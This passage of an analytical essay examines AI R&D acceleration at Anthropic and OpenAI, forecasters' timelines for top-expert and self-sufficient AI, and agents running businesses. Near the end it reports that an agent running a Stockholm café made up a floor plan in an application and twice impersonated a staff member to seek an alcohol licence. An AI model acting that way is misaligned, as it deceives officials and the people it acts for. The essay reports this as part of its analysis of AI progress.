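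Anthropic reports a bigger change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached it, and in September it again found no sustained doubling due to AI. Later that month, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7 times. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

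The best outside check on Anthropic's figures is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the speed-up was 1.9 times.

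The table compares these estimates. The last column shows how long it would take to close a skill gap that needs ten years at the earlier pace, if progress on that gap speeds up as much as general progress.

| Estimate | Speed compared with earlier progress | Years to close a ten-year gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's version of the index against Epoch AI's trend | 1.17 | 8.5 |
| METR, when it includes other companies' models | 1.4 | 7.1 |
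| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | At most 6.7 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| METR, on Anthropic's index with unreleased models | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Top of METR's range | 3 | 3.3 |

None of these speeds would close a ten-year gap within months. They are close to what models of the feedback loop predict for agents that only do engineering, though the pace could rise as agents take on more of the research.

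### Why Anthropic's pace doubled

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR doesn't think any of them explains why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration in October came from AI, mostly from agents assisting researchers rather than working alone.

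If 80% refers to the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 plus 80% of 0.9). METR stresses that this share is very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster.

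There are several other explanations:

- Anthropic may have been catching up. Naam thinks much of its public acceleration came from closing the distance to the leading models. METR's lower figure of 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, which Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports, fits this explanation.
- Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, Mythos, in 2026. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump at Mythos fits the data well if progress was also about 1.6 times as fast afterwards. METR argues against a jump alone.
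- Spending has grown. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, though it leaves open how much came from AI.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was a jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out. There are only three of these, and dprkay suspects that the first two are versions of models Anthropic has already released. If so, the three provide less independent evidence than three separate models would.

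Agents have probably made Anthropic's progress faster, but by less than the full factor of 1.9. OpenAI's lower figure is harder to explain. Its researchers also use agents heavily, but it reports only 16.4 points a year, while Anthropic's recent trend is about 29. Part of the difference may come from the companies using different versions of the index. OpenAI also restricted some of its research for safety reasons in the summer of 2026, which may have slowed its progress.

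### What would have happened without the agents

Suppose agents were bad at some skill in March and good at it in September, while researchers used more and more agents. Showing whether the agents closed the gap would require comparing that progress with progress over the same six months without them. No company has that comparison, because its researchers, computing power and agents all changed at once.

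ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% around its release in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which allows a like-for-like comparison between models. So one of AI's best-known weaknesses had shrunk considerably in about six months. Figuring out unfamiliar rules is also part of learning on the job, so this gap is relevant to the claim.

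Agents helped build GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all of its core ideas, and computing power had also grown. If AI help made research 1.2 times as fast, the same progress would have taken about seven months without it, and if it made research 1.9 times as fast, about eleven. In either case, the scores alone would have shown a weakness disappearing within a year.

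A fast repair is therefore weak evidence for premises 3 and 4, that automated research can close the gaps and will do so quickly. It shows that some gaps close fast, which weakens the case for very long timelines. But it may also mean that ordinary progress closes them before automated research can, as the stronger version of the circularity objection implies.

OpenAI's safety restrictions were close to a natural experiment on computing power, though not on agents. When OpenAI limited work on Astra in August, the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59% within a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. This fits the view that computing power limits research. It also suggests that agents that write experiments faster mostly lengthen the queue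 of experiments waiting to run, unless they also help researchers choose better ones.

### Whether the unevenness is shrinking

Most of these figures are averages, which can rise while the weakest skills stay where they are. OpenAI's rates for particular kinds of work would be the best measure of unevenness, but they cover a single recent period. In that period, the rates for monitoring runs and writing serving code differed by 54 points. OpenAI has not published the same breakdown for an earlier date, so it is unclear whether the gap was wider or narrower in March.

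There is some evidence that the gap between agents' success rates on shorter and longer tasks is narrowing. In March, their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks was 57% of their rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October it was 76%. If researchers had not become more selective about the long tasks they delegated, agents' coherence over a working day improved faster than their general ability. These figures don't measure coherence over weeks, which a research project or a business requires.

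Other evidence suggests that agents are improving faster on scored work than on unscored work. Naam finds that the length of tasks agents do reliably at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predicted. METR's estimate that Anthropic doubled its pace also applies to well-defined tasks, so METR warns that its index may overstate the real improvement. If agents improve fastest where a program can check their work, the remaining gaps will increasingly be in work that is hard to check.

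The capabilities index can't show whether gaps between skills are closing, because it puts every ability on one scale. The published internal data are about AI research, so they don't show whether agents have become better at dealing with customers, running a business or doing physical work.

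## How long forecasters expect between automated research and self-sustaining agents

The companies' figures cover only AI research, so evidence on how soon other skills would follow has to come from elsewhere. Several people who study the question have published dates for automated research and for later milestones. The interval between these dates matters more to the claim than the dates themselves. A forecaster who expects automated research in 2031 and the other skills in 2032 expects the gaps to close as quickly as one who expects them in 2028 and 2029.

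These forecasters predict when two milestones harder than self-sustaining agents will arrive, but not when self-sustaining agents themselves will. The first milestone is top-expert AI, which would do virtually any cognitive work at least as well as the best human experts. The second is self-sufficient AI, which would need no people at all. A top-expert AI could run a business well enough to pay for its own servers, so self-sustaining agents should be possible by the date of top-expert AI at the latest, and perhaps well before.

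### Greenblatt's dates

Ryan Greenblatt gives his forecasts in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), published after agents had done better at software engineering than he expected. He uses Cotra's idea of parity, which AI reaches in a field when going back to 2020 AI would do more harm than firing everyone who works in that field. His median date for parity is early 2031 in AI research at the leading company, and late 2034 across the AI supply chain and in winning wars, which together include mining, construction, manufacturing and military strategy.

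The dates are nearly four years apart, but Greenblatt warns that subtracting medians overstates the wait. For example, if research parity is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years, and the next milestone is equally likely to take another 1, 2 or 6, each step has a median of 2 years but the total has a median of 7, because either step can be the slow one. Subtracting 2 from 7 gives 5 years for a step with a median of 2. Greenblatt's own medians for research parity and top-expert AI are about 3.5 years apart, yet he thinks the wait between them would be about 1.75 years if parity came before 2035. He would expect a shorter wait if parity came early, such as in mid-2028.

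A wait of under two years fits premise 4, which concerns speed, but the wait starts only once AI is worth more than all of a company's researchers. AI can't reach that point unless it can carry on without them, which takes research judgment and coherence over long projects. Greenblatt's median forecast put that point about five years after early 2026. Only the remaining gaps, such as dealing with people and physical work, would then have to close in the 1.75 years.

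He doesn't expect faster engineering to give agents good judgment soon. He thinks their judgment improves much more slowly than their general ability and transfers poorly between fields, so outside the fields that companies train on heavily, it depends on pre-training. He guesses that pre-training advances two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

Greenblatt's own trials fit this. He wrote software to coordinate many agents and gave them two huge programming projects whose results were easy to check. They did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, improving something people had already optimised well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding good ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each. Still, Greenblatt thinks much AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting research,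 so agents that are very fast engineers with mediocre research taste could speed it up a lot while people supplied the ideas.

Anthropic's test of research decisions does not clearly contradict him. Claude chose the better next step 64% of the time, but Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that this figure comes from cases in which the researcher had taken a wrong direction. Where researchers thought they had chosen well, Claude proposed something better only 20% of the time.

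Physical work requires robots as well as capable AI. In the comments on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt says he expects top-expert AI and supply-chain parity at about the same time. If AI improves very fast, top-expert AI arrives first and parity follows shortly afterwards. If it improves more slowly, companies may build enough robots before any AI matches the best experts, since running a factory doesn't require that level of expertise. He says his view could change a lot because few people have analysed this seriously.

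### Cotra's milestones

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three thresholds for automating any sector. The lowest, adequacy, is the point at which machines can produce at least some output without people. Farming hasn't reached it, because tractors multiply the harvest but need drivers. The second, parity, is the one Greenblatt borrowed. At the third, supremacy, removing the people would increase output, as it already would for a team trying to win chess games cheaply.

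She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain of chips, factories and power. She thinks today's agents would probably get stuck within weeks if they replaced a company's researchers, though she isn't sure. She expects research adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Greenblatt reports her median forecasts as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity, about two and a half years later.

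Her interval is short because she expects AI at the end of this process to learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. It could then pick up robotics, mining and electrical engineering, and production parity would mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. If Patel is right that automated researchers wouldn't solve learning, her forecast no longer explains how automated research would lead to these other skills and to production parity.

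Agents have to gain research judgment and creativity through ordinary progress before they can fully automate AI research. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of that year, partly because agents still seemed worse than people at both skills.

She is less sure that long-horizon coherence needs fixing. A month-long software project usually splits into pieces that different people can do, so agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing the work and keeping good records. She doubts this would work completely, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suspects that agents do so well on easily checked projects largely because such projects are easy to divide among workers who know little about the whole. If so, agents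 could speed up a lot of research while still learning poorly on the job, and people would have to stay closely involved for longer.

### Cotra and Lee on robots and tacit knowledge

Forecasters disagree most about self-sufficient AI. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, a median of fifty years, and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening. Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive skills within a decade, so the disagreement isn't mainly about thinking ability.

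Lee reasons from products he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The robots worked and were useful, but the company that makes them has grown much more slowly than he expected, perhaps because they need human upkeep and the margins are thin. He also expects firms to use specialised machines for 95 to 99% of a job and a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than using a humanoid robot. The remaining work would keep people employed at particular mines or telephone poles.

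Lee's argument about tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down, bears more directly on automated research. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Automated AI researchers would be in a similar position, however good they were at AI research.

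Cotra answers that companies would train AI on this knowledge in advance because doing so would be profitable, and that sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and failing a few times. Only the second answer relies on automated research. The first relies on ordinary commercial automation, and Lee questions how profitable that would be. A factory that replaced its staff would save some salaries, but he doesn't see why it would make chips much faster. Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than manufacturers can supply, so anything that helps build new factories would be profitable. Lee accepts that more factories would make money, but suspects that the scarce input is the expertise of engineers in Taiwan.

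She also asks Lee whether they should extrapolate if production of good robots doubled every year. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, annual doubling would bring the total to one million after about six years and 100 million after a little over twelve. Her ten-year forecast therefore requires faster growth or a supply chain that runs on fewer robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that humanoid robots are scaling faster than many products did at this stage, but from very small numbers, and that most buyers want them for research or marketing.

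Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt AI quickly once it is capable enough. In a January 2026 Planned Obsolescence post, she doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the industry by more than a couple of years. She told 80,000 Hours that she expects top-expert AI in the early 2030s, and that AI might then take over all the physical work of making more AI within a year or two, using human workers to build its first robots.

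Most of Lee's argument doesn't apply to self-sustaining agents, which can rent servers that people maintain. He thinks AI could in principle run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people. So he can expect self-sufficient AI in fifty years without ruling out self-sustaining agents in ten.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

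In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that the task lengths METR measures were doubling faster than they had thought. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks he assumed an automated coder must complete 80% of the time, from those that take a person three years to those that take one year.

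The forecasters' medians for top-expert AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the interval hardly changed. After seeing fast progress in coding, they expected the sequence to start sooner but saw little reason to think it would go faster.

Kokotajlo expects the interval to be about a year. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* read a 50% chance of top-expert AI by July 2029 off the charts, asked whether that included designing a complex machine with hundreds of parts as well as an expert mechanical engineer could, and was told that it did. Lifland's median for top-expert AI moved from January 2035 at the start of the year to about mid-2033, three years after his date for the automated coder. In April 2025 he had estimated it by simply adding one year to his date for the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder.

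| Forecaster | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Distance between medians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder, mid-2028 | Top-expert AI, about mid-2029 | About 1 year |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research, early 2030 | Parity in AI production, mid-2032 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland | Automated coder, mid-2030 | Top-expert AI, about mid-2033 | About 3 years |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research, early 2031 | Top-expert AI, about mid-2034 | About 3.5 years |
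| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research, early 2031 | Parity in the supply chain and conflict, late 2034 | Nearly 4 years |

Kokotajlo expects the shortest interval, even though the most skills have to develop during it. His interval starts with an automated coder, which needs only engineering skill, so research judgment and the other missing skills all have to develop within that year. Of these forecasters, he relies most heavily on the claim that automated research would quickly close the remaining skill gaps. In August 2026 the project changed its model so that software gains wait for a training run, and this lengthened the modelled interval somewhat.

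In Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 study, the FutureSearch forecasters expected the superhuman coder to arrive later than either Lifland or Jurkovic did. They therefore expected the feedback loop to start later, but this forecast does not cover how fast the loop would run once it had started.

### How much of the interval automated research explains

A short interval between two milestones could mean either that automated research closed the remaining gaps quickly or that the gaps were already small. Suppose top-expert AI arrives 1.75 years after research parity. If research went five times as fast throughout, the interval would contain almost nine years' worth of ordinary progress, most of it due to automation. If research went 1.5 times as fast, the interval would contain only about two and a half years' worth, so the gaps must have been nearly closed when it began. The forecasters' published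 medians are consistent with either case, though Cotra and Kokotajlo clearly expect large speed-ups.

Another commenter on Greenblatt's post thinks that current AI mostly helps companies make the easier advances sooner. An advance otherwise due in 2029 might come in 2028, but one due in 2035 would still come in 2034 or 2035 because it depends on something AI can't yet help with. If the missing skills are the harder kind, automated engineering shortens the wait by months at most.

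Kokotajlo and Lifland report that some AI company researchers they respect expect automated research sooner than they do, and that many others expect it later. According to one researcher Wiblin spoke to, work that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago now takes an afternoon because of shared code and better tools. By Wiblin's account, this gain in productivity has only kept progress roughly constant. The comparison with automated research is loose, since better tools didn't choose experiments, but the gain is a case in which much faster engineering did not lead to explosive progress.

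### Shared assumptions and shifting definitions

These four people's forecasts are not fully independent. Greenblatt took the parity milestone from Cotra, and Cotra and the AI Futures Project took the top-expert AI milestone from Greenblatt. Cotra works at METR, whose measurements the AI Futures Project uses to set its dates. Kokotajlo chose one of his parameters partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. The AI Futures Project also traces its method back through several models to a 2020 report by Cotra, which gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. She now expects top-expert AI about two decades sooner than that. The forecasters' agreement on a wait of a few years therefore doesn't rule out that they all overestimate how much automation speeds up research.

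Forecasts also depend on how the milestone is defined. Cotra thinks that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can double or triple the median wait. Her own earlier definition of fully automated research allowed progress to slow by up to 25% without human researchers, while Greenblatt's allows about 5%. On a panel she joined, seven or eight of about ten people expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When she pressed some of them, they fell back on a much weaker definition of such AI.

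The uncertainty around these medians is also wide. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of research parity by the end of 2028, more than two years before his median, and says his numbers shifted noticeably within a week.

### Agents that already run businesses

Experiments in which agents have to make money provide evidence that doesn't depend on these models. Wiblin describes a simulated test in which an AI model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. The best models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, while the test's designers think a good human player would make over $60,000. If that tenfold yearly growth continued, models would reach the human level in about nine months, by spring 2027, which is earlier than any date in the table. The projection is fragile because the winning strategy in the simulation is odd and some recent models have done worse after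 training made them less ruthless.

Real shops are harder for AI agents to run. Andon Labs, the company behind these trials, put agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent hired two baristas, found an electricity supplier and applied for outdoor seating, but it made up the floor plan in the application and twice impersonated a member of staff to try to get an alcohol licence. In two months the café took $10,378 in sales, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent. Wiblin thinks the shop's agent handles daily operations fairly well but gives almost no thought to long-term strategy.

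These losses probably understate how close agents are to supporting themselves, because a self-sustaining agent wouldn't have to pay rent on a shop and could choose an easier business, such as selling software. The weakness in strategy would still be a problem in any business. If agents like these make a steady profit before AI matches humans at research, self-sustaining agents will have arrived without the help of automated research.
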